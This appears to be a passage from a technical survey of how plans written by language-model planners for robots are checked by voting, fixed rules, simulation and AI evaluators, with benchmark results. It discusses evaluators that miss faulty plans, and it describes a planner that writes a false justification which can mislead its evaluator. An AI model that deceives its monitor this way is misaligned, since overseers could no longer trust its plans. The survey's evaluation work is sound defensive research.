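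Voting with the tree can also discard useful votes. With the three battery plans, unscrewing the module wins the first vote 2–1, which eliminates X's branch. Y's next action is to pull the plug and Z's is to unscrew the busbar, so the second vote is tied 1–1. Two of the three planners put the plug before the busbar, but X's vote no longer counts because X's plan started differently. The designer can fix this by asking every planner again after each chosen action, as MAKER does. X could then vote for pulling the plug, and the safe action would win 2–1. This can all happen in text before the robot moves, as long as software keeps track of what each action would change.

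### Merging plans into a graph

An older approach combines pieces of different plans. Sakib and Sun (2024), in *Consolidating Trees of Robotic Plans Generated Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write five plans for each cooking task. The plans consisted of units that each listed an action, the objects it needed and the objects it produced. Software removed units with missing parts or impossible changes of state, such as "chopped" becoming "whole", and joined the rest into a graph. Each action had a score for how hard it was for the robot, such as 0.1 for pouring and 0.4 for scooping, and the software searched for the route from the ingredients to the finished dish with the lowest total score. For 25% of recipes, the merged graph contained a plan with a lower total score than GPT-4's first one.

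Sakib and Sun had people check the results because two very different plans for the same dish can both be valid.

In a safety setting, merging plans into a graph can let one planner's mistake override a correct majority, which a vote would prevent. Suppose four planners pull the service plug before unscrewing the busbar and a fifth leaves it in. Pulling the plug takes effort, so the route that takes the least effort may be the fifth planner's. The filter for impossible changes wouldn't help, because the busbar can be unscrewed whether or not the plug is out. The chosen route may also mix steps from several plans, in which case no planner has proposed the whole plan and an evaluator has to check it from the beginning.

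### Letting an evaluator choose

*Sherlock* (2025) describes how a language model can settle a vote between answers by either writing a new answer from all of them or selecting the existing answer closest to the majority. Selection takes less compute, but it can't reconcile answers that have nothing exactly in common. An evaluator can avoid this problem by judging each plan separately and forwarding the first acceptable one. In the battery example, it would approve X immediately, even though Y and Z were different.

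The drawback is that a plan no longer needs support from a second planner, so safety depends entirely on the evaluator. On difficult tasks, extra planners can increase the risk that a faulty plan gets through. If all six planners propose faulty plans and the evaluator misses 10% of such plans independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, compared with 10% for a single planner.

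### The battery-disassembly experiment

Erdogan and colleagues' two-armed disassembly system, described earlier, uses an evaluator in this way. In the journal version of the work, *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2026) first tried eight openly available language models, giving each five trials. Only Qwen3-32B succeeded every time, and most of the others failed by breaking the output format or taking too long.

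Qwen3-32B then served as every planner and as the evaluator. The evaluator's prompt repeated the planner's instructions and summarised the same procedure for working out the right list, so a mistake in that procedure would have affected both roles.

Erdogan and colleagues ran each of the 600 requests, which covered 200 real scenes, three times in each of five configurations, for 9,000 runs.

| Configuration | Whole plan correct | First action correct | Average time |
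|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 76.1% | 86.6% | 5.6 s |
| Three planners and the AI evaluator | 78.7% | 86.3% | 21.9 s |
| Three planners, the AI evaluator and the filter | 79.6% | 87.1% | 22.2 s |
| Six planners and the AI evaluator | 81.6% | 88.8% | 32.5 s |
| Six planners, the AI evaluator and the filter | 82.4% | 89.4% | 32.7 s |

The filter, which deletes items that don't match the scene description, had the clearest effect. It raised whole-plan correctness by 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points and took about 0.2 seconds. Going from three planners to six with the same evaluator raised correctness by 2.9 points and took about 10.6 seconds longer.

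The evaluator's contribution is harder to separate, because no configuration paired it with a single planner or used several planners without it. It must have rejected some wrong lists in favour of correct ones, because if it had approved everything, the result would always have been the first planner's list and correctness would have stayed near 76%. The results don't include its miss rate or false rejection rate.

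With three planners and the evaluator, the first action was correct in 86.3% of runs, compared with 86.6% for a single planner. Erdogan and colleagues count this among their statistically significant gains, although their table shows a slight fall. Their significance tests also treat the 1,800 runs per configuration as independent, but these were 600 requests repeated three times. The gains in whole-plan correctness are probably still real, because they passed the usual threshold for significance by a wide margin.

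The full system took almost six times as long as one planner, though this matters less in battery disassembly than in a faster task. In the trial with seven volunteers, reaching an approved plan took 198 seconds on average, while an expert who entered the coordinates by hand took about 300 seconds. The comparison is rough because the expert did only three runs and planned a different task.

The journal version reports the same results as the 2025 preprint but makes more careful claims. It adds that the filter's guarantee holds only relative to the object detector's output, so the guarantee doesn't cover parts that the detector missed or put in the wrong place. The preprint says the system can adapt to different environments and robots, whereas the journal version says the design could in principle transfer if engineers replaced the vision and motion software. Both versions suggest that mixing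 different models might work better than sampling one, but neither tests this.

The journal abstract describes the resulting plans as safe, but the experiment measured correctness, not harm. The evaluator had to return an empty list if it found no acceptable plan, and this counted as wrong even though stopping is often the safest response. The improvement could therefore have come entirely from fixing harmless mistakes, with just as many dangerous plans as before. Erdogan and colleagues calculated the first-action scores by reviewing their recorded outputs, and they could count the dangerous plans the same way.

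## Checking a plan with fixed rules and in simulation

An evaluator has to check every plan before the robot moves. The simplest kind predicts the state after each action and compares it with fixed rules. A simulator also predicts movements and contacts. Both methods use a model of the scene, so a mistake in the model can lead to a wrong result.

### Stepping through a plan

To the precondition check described earlier, a full rule-based evaluator adds a list of standing rules that must hold in every state. The algorithm fits in a few lines:

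```
state = the facts in the scene description
for each action in the plan:
    if any precondition of the action is false in state:
        reject, and report the action and the precondition
    update state with the action's effects
    if any standing rule is false in state:
        reject, and report the action and the rule
approve
```

In the battery example, let the standing rule be that the service plug is out whenever an arm is at the busbar. Suppose also that each arm can hold only one thing. A planner proposes a plan in which arm A frees its gripper by putting the plug back where it came from:

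1. Arm A pulls out the service plug.
2. Arm B unscrews the busbar and stays there.
3. Arm A pushes the plug back in.
4. Arm B lifts out the busbar.
5. Arm A unscrews the module.
6. Arm A lifts the module onto the bench.

| After step | Preconditions of the step | Plug | Arm A | Arm B | Busbar | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | in | empty | away | fixed | holds |
| 1 | arm A empty: true | out | holds plug | away | fixed | holds |
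| 2 | plug out: true | out | holds plug | at busbar | loose | holds |
| 3 | arm A holds plug: true | in | empty | at busbar | loose | **broken** |

Step 3 passes the precondition test, but arm B's tool is still on the busbar when the circuit goes live. The evaluator rejects the plan at step 3 without checking step 4.

An evaluator that checked only preconditions would reject this plan one step later, because lifting the busbar requires the plug to be out. But it would approve a version in which arm B backs away at step 4 instead, since backing away has no such precondition.

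Stopping at the first violation makes sense because an action may not have its listed effects if its preconditions are false, so the evaluator can't reliably predict the later states. But a plan with three faults may then need three rounds of checking and repair.

### Invariants, guards and abort conditions

The rules in this example apply to every battery job, but some hazards depend on the particular task and on who is nearby. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, propose writing a "task safety contract" for each job. It contains three kinds of condition, which for the battery might look like this:

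| Kind | What it requires | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Must be true in every state | The plug is out while an arm is at the busbar |
| Guard | Must be true just before a given type of action | A meter has read zero volts before an arm lifts the busbar |
| Abort condition | Must never become true | A person is within one metre of an arm |

Suppose a plan has actions a₁ to a_L and passes through states s₀ to s_L. An invariant must hold in every sᵢ. A guard must hold in sᵢ₋₁ whenever aᵢ is the type of action it applies to. An abort condition must be false in every sᵢ.

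When the evaluator checks a plan in advance, an abort condition is equivalent to an invariant with a "not" in front. The two differ during execution, when a monitor rechecks the contract against the current scene. The monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. If someone walks up to the robot between two actions, the abort condition can stop the next one from starting. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then refuses all further actions.

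SafeGate, the system that produces these contracts, first uses a language model to list hazards based on the command, the scene and the system's information about the user. Software matches each hazard to a library of templates written by people, who drew on the international safety standard for personal care robots. A fixed set of rules then authorises the command, rejects it or asks for more information. If a hazard has no template, the system won't proceed until someone has written one. Once the command is authorised, software produces the contract by filling in the templates with the objects in the scene.

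SafeGate gives the finished contract to the evaluator and also, in English, to the planner. This probably helps the planner write acceptable plans, but an omission from the contract can affect both. If the language model doesn't list electric shock as a hazard, the planner gets no warning about it and the evaluator has no condition to check.

In the main test, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. RoboGuard and SELP, the two rule-generating systems described earlier, authorised 39 and 26 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the commands directly, authorised none of the unsafe commands but only 43 of the safe ones.

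The test covered only the gate that judges commands before any plan exists, so its results don't measure how well the contracts work. It also put RoboGuard and SELP at a disadvantage, because they were designed to make plans follow rules, not to screen requests. Zero failures in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Obi and colleagues evaluate the contracts themselves only qualitatively, in trials on a real robot where they found the invariants useful as a shield during execution. They give no miss rate for faulty plans.

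### How much rule checks catch

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of checking preconditions before execution. Its evaluator is about 250 lines of Python and uses no AI model. It tracks a few facts, such as what the robot is holding and which containers are open. For example, the robot can pick up an object only if it has found the object and its hand is empty.

The evaluator checked plans from four language models on 38 tasks in a household simulator. It blocked 206 actions whose preconditions were false. The test of whether this helped was step success, the share of a plan's steps that the simulator accepted. The evaluator has no access to this score and can't raise it just by approving a step.

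| Planner | Change in step success with the check | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole plan in one go | +0.107 | Yes |
| Reasons step by step first | +0.081 | No |
| Breaks the task into sub-goals first | +0.041 | No |
| SAGE's own planner, which already checks its plans | +0.016 | No |

The check helped most when the planner had the least structure of its own, as one would expect, since better planners make fewer errors to catch.

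The rules test whether an action is physically possible, although Bui and colleagues call the blocked actions unsafe. A robot that tries to put a cup in a closed cupboard will usually just fail, so the count of 206 is weak evidence of how many accidents such a check would prevent. On a separate benchmark of 305 household tasks, the check removed redundant steps but left the correctness of the plans unchanged.

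They also show that software can learn most of these rules from records of which actions succeeded and which failed. It recovered 14 of 16 rules in the original simulator. Learning rules this way would save a lot of work on feasibility rules, but it might never produce the service-plug rule, because unscrewing a live busbar can succeed.

The check takes only 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small computer of the kind that robots carry, so a designer can run many rule-based evaluators. Most of the effort goes into writing good rules for them.

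*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much the rules matter. Its system, VIRF, uses a logic program to check household plans against a knowledge base of hazards. The program can infer, for example, that a metal pot in a running microwave will cause sparks. It then sends the planner an explanation, and the planner tries again. The team wrote some of the rules, and a language model drafted others from safety documents for an expert to approve.

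They tested VIRF on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks that includes dangerous requests. The versions in the table differ mainly in the rules available to the checker:

| Version | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly rejected | Unsafe tasks not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without a checker | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% | 32.7% |
| Checker with document-based rules only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% | 31.9% |
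| Checker with hand-written rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% | 19.5% |
| Checker with both | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The document-based rules made almost no difference by themselves, even though the same logic program checked the plans. This was because the rules covered hazards such as food contamination and chemicals, which the benchmark mostly lacks.

Presumably the 0.0% and the 12.1% differ because the planner sometimes answered a dangerous request with a plan that contained no dangerous action. Rejecting one safe task in five is a lot, but the planner without a checker already turned down 16.5% of safe tasks, so the checker isn't responsible for most of the false rejections. The figure rose to 33.0% when VIRF rejected plans without explaining why.

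A much simpler measure, putting the safety rules in the planner's prompt without a checker, cut hazardous plans from 11.9% to 0.9%. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from having the rules. Checking plans against them removed the last percentage point, which may matter a great deal near high voltage.

When a fact is missing from the scene description, VIRF treats it as unknown and asks the user about it, whereas the PDDL-style evaluator in the battery example treats it as false. Treating "the plug is out" as false is harmless, because the evaluator then rejects the plan. Treating "a person is nearby" as false is dangerous, because the evaluator could then approve a plan that endangers that person.

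The main weakness of the 0.0% result is that the checker worked from a scene description that people had verified by hand. VIRF's own vision system was 76.3% accurate on a set of 30 scenes. Wu, Zheng and colleagues did test some errors in the description, such as an object listed as both plastic and metal or a liquid of unknown type, and VIRF stopped to ask a question every time. But these errors all left a contradiction or gap in the description. If the vision system labels a metal pot as plastic and nothing contradicts the label, nothing would trigger a question.

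### What happens between the listed actions

A plan can also be dangerous because of something it doesn't mention. Suppose a robot must keep out of a construction area, and its plan is just "go to the laboratory". The plan never names the construction area, so it satisfies the rule. But if the only corridor to the laboratory runs through the construction area, the robot will drive into it.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by expanding each action before checking it. The method needs the plan, the rule, a map and a statement of which routes the robot's navigation software may take. A checker follows each permitted route and tests the rule at every region. It approves the plan only if no permitted route breaks the rule. Otherwise it reports a route that does and, if the robot can be made to follow a particular route, looks for the most efficient safe one.

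Checking only one route can miss a danger that checking all permitted routes would catch. In one of the test cases, two routes to the goal were equally short, but only one was safe. The navigation software happened to select the safe one. A check of that route alone would have approved the plan, even though the robot could have taken the unsafe route next time.

In 12 cases with a hazard hidden between actions, the original check accepted every plan and the expanded check rejected every one. The expanded check was also correct on all 16 control cases. Das and colleagues built the 12 cases to contain hidden hazards, so the result shows that the method works but not how common the problem is.

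In a second test, RoboGuard checked 14 plans from SPINE, a language-model planner for mobile robots. In every scene, RoboGuard had written the correct rule against entering the construction area. It reached a verdict on nine of the plans. Four of these would have taken the robot through the construction area, and RoboGuard approved two of them because they named only the destination.

The other five plans produced errors instead of verdicts. All were for inspection tasks, and the planner wrote the inspection details in a format the checker couldn't read. Mismatches like this are easy to overlook when engineers combine components from different teams. The system should treat an error as a rejection, because the checker hasn't established that the plan is safe.

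For two arms, timing matters as well as the route. In the battery example, arm A might carry the plug to the tray just as arm B swings towards the busbar. Each movement is fine by itself, but the arms collide. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, check for this by turning each robot's plan into a trajectory, which gives its position at every moment. If ξ₁(t) and ξ₂(t) are the positions of two robots at time t, the check is

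> ‖ξ₁(t) − ξ₂(t)‖ ≥ d_min for every t

The robots must always stay at least a minimum distance apart, which was 7 metres in the driving simulations. If the check fails, one planner receives the place and time of the predicted conflict and tries again. Robot arms need a more detailed check, because an elbow can hit something even when the grippers are far apart.

### Rehearsing a plan in simulation

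Checking trajectories covers more than true-or-false facts, and a physics simulator can check more still. The symbolic evaluator can check that arm B's gripper is empty before it lifts the busbar, but not whether the arm can reach the busbar, the grip will hold, or the bar will catch on the casing on its way out.

Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the PRoC3S*, use a simulator to check exactly this sort of thing. Their system works as follows:

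1. A language model writes a plan as a short program with some numbers left open, such as where to put down a block.
2. Software tries out many values for these numbers and runs each resulting plan in a simulator.
3. The simulator tests whether the arm can reach each position, whether anything collides, whether each grasp is stable and whether each object stays where the robot puts it.
4. If a plan passes, it goes to the robot. If none passes, the language model gets a summary of the most common problems and writes a new program.

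Suppose a robot has to put a green block in a bowl, but an orange block is on top of the green one. The language model's first program ignores the orange block, and the simulator reports a collision at the first step. The next program moves the orange block out of the way.

In 20 trials, a real robot arm had to line up blocks, sort them into bowls or gather objects together. The system found no plan in one trial. The simulator approved a plan in each of the other 19, but 5 of these plans failed when the robot carried them out. Three failed because of bad grasps, one because the robot collided with an object, and one because the robot collided with itself.

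The simulator had tested for grasps and collisions in all of these plans, so the failures involved known hazards. Curtis and colleagues attribute them to differences between the simulation and reality. The language model was an early version of GPT-4, but a newer one wouldn't necessarily help, because the errors arose after the plan was written. MIT EECS's article about the work, *Teaching a robot its limits, to complete open-ended tasks safely*, overstates the result when it describes the simulator as ensuring that the plan will work in the real world, since about a quarter of approved plans failed.

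A simulator can differ from reality by leaving things out. *Verify2Act* (2026) trains a plan checker on data from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot's workspace. The twin has no robot arm, so blocks move to their new positions on their own. This data may be enough for the checker to learn whether a stack of blocks will stand, but not whether the robot's elbow will knock it over.

Even the properties that a simulator includes may have the wrong values. Nobody knows the exact friction of a particular screw, for example. *VPTwin* (2026) runs each sequence of actions under ten randomly varied physics settings and uses the results to help predict what the real camera would see. Differences between the outcomes can show that a plan works only within a narrow range of friction. But a plan that fails under 10% of plausible settings still has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding in all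 ten runs, if the runs are independent.

Building the simulation used to take a lot of work, which limited its use for robots that go to new places. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) automates this work. The software takes the map a robot builds with its cameras and finds or generates a 3D model for each object. A language model determines what the robot can do with each object. A scene of about 30 objects takes around five minutes to build with ready-made 3D models and an hour with generated ones. Feedback from the simulation and an AI judge's verdicts together raised the success of plans from three GPT-5 models by about 39% on average.

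Gauthier and colleagues mention an old saying among roboticists that simulations are "doomed to succeed". Building the simulation automatically makes one version of this problem worse. If the robot's cameras miss an object, it is missing from the map and therefore from the simulation, so a plan can succeed in simulation even if that object would make it fail in reality.

### The Perseverance drives

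The most prominent use of an AI planner with a simulation check has been on Mars. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards, such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produce waypoints. Before sending the drive commands to Mars, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran them through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

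NASA JPL says this step was meant to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the way.

People also reviewed the routes and made small changes. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. The rover's drivers adjusted it there because they had pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, that showed the ripples more clearly. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier one, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got free.

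The correction shows how diversity can be useful, because it came from a different source of data. A second evaluator using the same orbital pictures might well have approved Claude's original route. Anthropic doesn't say whether the simulation had also flagged the ripples.

Both drives succeeded, but two drives are too few to show that the failure rate is low. It's also unclear how much the simulation contributed, because the rover has its own system for steering around obstacles between waypoints.

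### From a valid plan to a safe outcome

A rule-based evaluator's approval shows that a plan satisfies the specification if the scene is as described and each action has its listed effects. Either assumption can be wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, points out that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe movements or to contact errors that the robot can't recover from. For example, Arm B might do everything in the right order but let its screwdriver slip across two terminals of a charged module.

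Errors in the scene description, as noted earlier, mislead the planner and every evaluator at once. Suppose the object detector labels the busbar as a mounting bracket, and a planner proposes unscrewing the "bracket" before pulling the service plug. The evaluators described above would respond as follows:

- The step-by-step evaluator finds that the gripper is empty and that no arm is at a busbar, so the plan passes.
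- The contract has a guard for lifting busbars but none for brackets, so the plan passes.
- The route check finds no forbidden region near the bracket, so the plan passes.
- The simulator shows a piece of metal of the right size coming out cleanly, so the plan passes.

That makes four approvals of a plan that puts a tool on a live conductor.

An undetected person causes the same problem. Suppose a technician leans in behind arm A, where the camera can't see them. The scene description contains no person, so the abort condition about people is false and the simulation has no person in it either. Checking again during execution doesn't help if the monitor uses the same camera.

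The designer can reduce this risk by using measurements that don't depend on the object detector. A voltage probe can test any metal part before a tool touches it, however the detector has labelled the part. A light curtain, which senses when something crosses a row of beams, can stop the arms without recognising what crossed it. The designer can also write the rules so that missing information blocks the plan. A rule that requires "no person detected" is satisfied when the camera is blocked, so the rule can instead require a signal from the light curtain that the area is clear.

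## Checking a plan with another AI model

Fixed rules and simulators catch only the hazards that someone has built into them. Suppose arm B lifts out the busbar and lays it on top of the battery module. The service plug is out, so the plan obeys the only safety rule and a rule-based evaluator approves it. But a bare metal bar across the terminals of a charged module causes a short circuit. A language model may well flag this hazard, because its training text covers batteries and short circuits.

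Designers use AI evaluators mainly for this reason. An AI evaluator might also catch a plan with a harmful goal, such as putting the charged module in a shredder.

A designer who uses an AI evaluator instead of an independently verified validator gives up a guarantee. Samani and Atkeson note that such a validator keeps invalid plans from reaching the robot, no matter how often the language model produces them. An AI evaluator has only an error rate, which someone has to measure on plans whose correct verdicts are already known.

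### Evaluators that suggest changes

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system in which a second language model, the "safety agent", reads the plan and a list of safety rules and writes comments. The planner then revises the plan. SAFER separates the two jobs because a long task fills the planner's prompt with the record of earlier steps, leaving less room for safety guidelines.

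The tests of SAFER covered 40 simulated tasks for teams of robot arms, drones and robot dogs. Compared with GPT-4o planning without a safety agent, SAFER had 47% fewer safety violations when it ran on GPT-4o and 77.5% fewer when it ran on DeepSeek-R1. The second figure reflects both the safety agent and the change of model, because the baseline was GPT-4o both times.

The scorer was another language model, which checked the finished plans against 15 kinds of risk. This weakens the evidence, since a hazard that both the safety agent and the scorer miss isn't counted. The GPT-4o plans still averaged about 18 violations in about 15 steps after the safety agent's comments, so many were probably minor. Khan and colleagues found no sign that the scorer favoured its own model's plans, but they don't compare its scores with human scores. They also don't report misses or false rejections, though the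 safety agent can't reject a plan anyway, because the planner decides how to use its comments.

Hariharan and colleagues had people label the errors instead. In their system, a language model goes through a plan line by line, marks unnecessary and missing actions, and gives its reasons. The planner makes the changes, and the cycle repeats up to five times. The test used 1,408 actions from recordings of people operating a simulated household robot. Each of four models served as evaluator with each of the four as planner:

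| Evaluator | Share of errors flagged (recall) | Share of flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62–68% | 98–100% |

The baseline, a set of fixed rules, flagged 22% of the errors, and 71% of its flags were right. The best results in the study's abstract, 90% recall and 100% precision, come from different pairs of models. The pair that reached 90% recall had 80% precision, so one flag in five was wrong. The pair that reached 100% precision missed about a third of the errors.

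The errors were mostly unnecessary or missing steps rather than hazards. They were also human errors, so the test can't show whether an AI evaluator tends to overlook the mistakes of a planner that runs on the same model.

False alarms matter more when the planner acts on them automatically. In one case, the evaluator wrongly flagged a step for removal from a table-setting plan, which was picking up a second plate. A missing plate is harmless, but if an evaluator marked a voltage test as unnecessary because the plug was already out, the planner would remove a precaution from a safe plan.

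VerifyLLM, by Grigorev and colleagues, also edits plans. A language model first translates the task into a formula in linear temporal logic. It then goes through the plan one action at a time, receiving each action with up to five actions before it and five after. It can keep, remove or move the action, or insert a missing prerequisite. A window of five actions on each side worked better than three or seven.

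The window limits which mistakes the evaluator can find. In the Nissan Leaf procedure described earlier, the first busbar comes off five steps after the service plug retainer, so the plug's removal is just inside the window. For any later busbar, the evaluator would have to judge the removal without knowing whether the plug was out.

Grigorev and colleagues compared the edited plans with reference plans for household tasks. With Claude, VerifyLLM cut the average number of ordering errors per plan from 16.5 to 9.5, but missing actions only fell from 10.3 to 10.2. Its plans scored 0.183 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, while the best rival method scored 0.071. However, the rival methods all ran on a very small Llama model, with which VerifyLLM scored only 0.098. The LTL formula contributed little, since VerifyLLM with Claude still scored 0.178 without it.

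These scores don't include misses or false rejections because VerifyLLM doesn't approve or reject plans. An evaluator that rewrites a plan also acts as a planner, so another evaluator should check the new version before the robot moves.

### Reasoning in stages

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025), in *SafePlan*, break the evaluator's job into stages, each with its own detailed prompt:

1. A language model screens the request. It considers in turn whether the law or society's values, the organisation's policies, or the needs of the people involved forbid it.
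2. If the request passes, the model writes down invariants, preconditions and postconditions, which are facts that should hold after an action.
3. Another language model uses these conditions to write the robot's program.
4. A language model checks the program against the conditions. If it finds faults in three successive checks, SafePlan blocks the program.

The conditions resemble the task safety contracts described earlier, but here a language model both writes and applies them. It can therefore write a correct precondition and still miss a violation.

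The main experiment tested only the screening stage, on 621 requests with scene descriptions. Of these, 494 were unsafe. The baseline was the same model with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted, ordinary prompt | Unsafe requests accepted, SafePlan | Safe requests refused, SafePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.3% | 7.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 6.3% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.8% | 7.7% | 42.5% |

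SafePlan cut the number of unsafe requests the three models accepted from 1,094 to 104, the 90.5% reduction that Obi and colleagues report. The models refused no safe requests with the ordinary prompt but between 29% and 43% of them with SafePlan, which would make a household robot very frustrating to use.

Performance also depended on the type of task. With SafePlan, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 4.7% of unsafe requests to handle objects but 28.9% of unsafe requests to assist people. Obi and colleagues suggest that requests involving care are harder to judge.

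The test of the later stages was much smaller, with 18 simulated tasks chosen because they tended to cause errors. The average success rate was 22% for GPT-4o alone and 84% to 95% with SafePlan. Blocking a faulty program counted as a success, as did running a program without a crash. The faults were things like missing objects and skills the robot didn't have, so the test provides little evidence about dangerous plans.

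### Training an evaluator on judged plans

The evaluators described so far are general-purpose models with special prompts. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead train small models specifically to check plans. PlanGuard receives a picture of the scene, the instruction and the whole plan, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" and can also give a reason. Its training data consisted of 13,692 plans from five planners, each labeled by a majority vote of three AI models.

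The test set contained 1,992 other plans, half safe and half unsafe. The larger version of PlanGuard was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues don't report misses and false rejections separately, but they can be worked out from two scores that they do report. One is the accuracy, A. The other is the F1 score, F, which combines precision and recall. When half the plans are unsafe,

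> miss rate = 1 − F(1 − A)/(1 − F)
>
> false rejection rate = 2(1 − A) − miss rate

Applying this to each part of the test and averaging gives approximately:

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Misses | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard, larger version | 87% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 32% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 14% | 27% |
| EMBGuard, judging each step separately | 61% | 13% | 65% |

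GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.5 missed more than twice as many unsafe plans, so accuracy alone gives a designer little basis for choosing between them.

All these results are probably too optimistic because of how the researchers built the test set. Experts reviewed the AI judges' labels and removed plans that were labeled wrongly or that they couldn't decide how to label. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removed the plans that had fooled the AI judges. Those plans are probably the hardest for an AI evaluator to judge, and they are also the most likely to fool several evaluators at once.

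### Judging the whole plan or one action at a time

EMBGuard, an earlier evaluator, does badly in the table because it judges each step separately and rejects the whole plan if it flags any one of them. A safe plan with more steps therefore has more chances to trigger a false alarm. Judging steps separately can also miss a danger. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a plan turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove, and each step looks harmless on its own.

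They built a small extra test from such cases, with 50 safe plans and 50 unsafe ones. Their published scores imply that PlanGuard caught 44 of the unsafe plans when it judged each plan as a whole and 30 when it judged the steps separately. But when judging whole plans, it also rejected 27 of the 50 safe ones. It evidently tended to reject this kind of plan without reliably distinguishing safe from unsafe.

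*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) judges one action at a time but keeps a record of what has changed. It first removes irrelevant objects from the scene description. For each action, a language model then receives the current state, the action and the list of earlier actions, and decides whether the action is malicious. If it is not, a second language model call predicts how the action changes the state, and the system stores the result for the next decision. Suppose a plan has the robot pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated things and then serve coffee in that cup. When PROTEA checks the coffee step, the stored state still lists the bleach.

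To test this, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviour into ordinary household plans, sometimes spreading the harmful steps far apart. The baseline was the same model judging the whole plan at once. The stored state considerably improved recall for three weaker models, including Phi-4, which had caught only 51% of malicious plans by judging them whole. It made three stronger models worse:

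| Model | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

These models caught about as many malicious plans as before but raised many more false alarms. They flagged harmless actions that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a bin, and classified wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels, as harmful.

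A stored state adds redundancy because the evaluator doesn't depend on the planner's account of what each action has achieved. If the planner wrongly treats the plug as removed, the evaluator's record can still show it plugged in. But the model that updates the record can make mistakes, and an early mistake affects every later verdict. If the effects of each action are written down, ordinary software could update the state more reliably.

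PROTEA's object filter partly undoes this independence, because it uses the plan to decide which objects are relevant. The battery plan with the missing step never mentions the service plug, so the filter could remove the plug from the scene description, and the evaluator would have no sign that anything was still connected. It would be safer to keep every object that could be hazardous, whether or not the plan mentions it.

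### Hiding the planner's reasons

A language model that writes a faulty plan can usually also write a convincing argument for it. Suppose a plan leaves the service plug in, with the false explanation that opening the lid has already disconnected the battery. An evaluator given this explanation may accept it and repeat the mistake. Without the explanation, the evaluator has to work out from the plan and the scene whether the circuit is live.

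Taheri and colleagues use this idea in RuleGraph, which they published in October 2026. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the system never passes the explanation to the evaluator. The rest of RuleGraph works as follows:

1. A language model turns six general principles, such as "never physically harm anyone", into rules for the particular scene. It doesn't receive the user's instruction.
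2. A language model splits the instruction into parts and decides which are legitimate, taking into account that harmless parts can be dangerous in combination.
3. The legitimate parts become the goal. If no safe goal remains, the system refuses.
4. For each relevant rule, the planner writes a separate plan. Software checks the preconditions, and the evaluator checks the plan against the rule. The planner can revise the plan several times.
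5. The planner combines these plans two at a time, and the evaluator checks each combination against all the rules involved, until one plan satisfies every rule.

One study compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard, SafePlan and a single AI evaluator that sends its comments back to the planner, running all of them on GPT-4o. The first test had 70 purely harmful instructions, and the second had 97 long instructions, most of which mixed a harmful request with legitimate ones. A language model labelled the results and people then verified every label, so this evidence is stronger than SAFER's.

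| System | Harm in the plan, 70 harmful instructions | Harm in the plan, 97 long instructions | Long instructions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 98.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Single AI evaluator | 4.3% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

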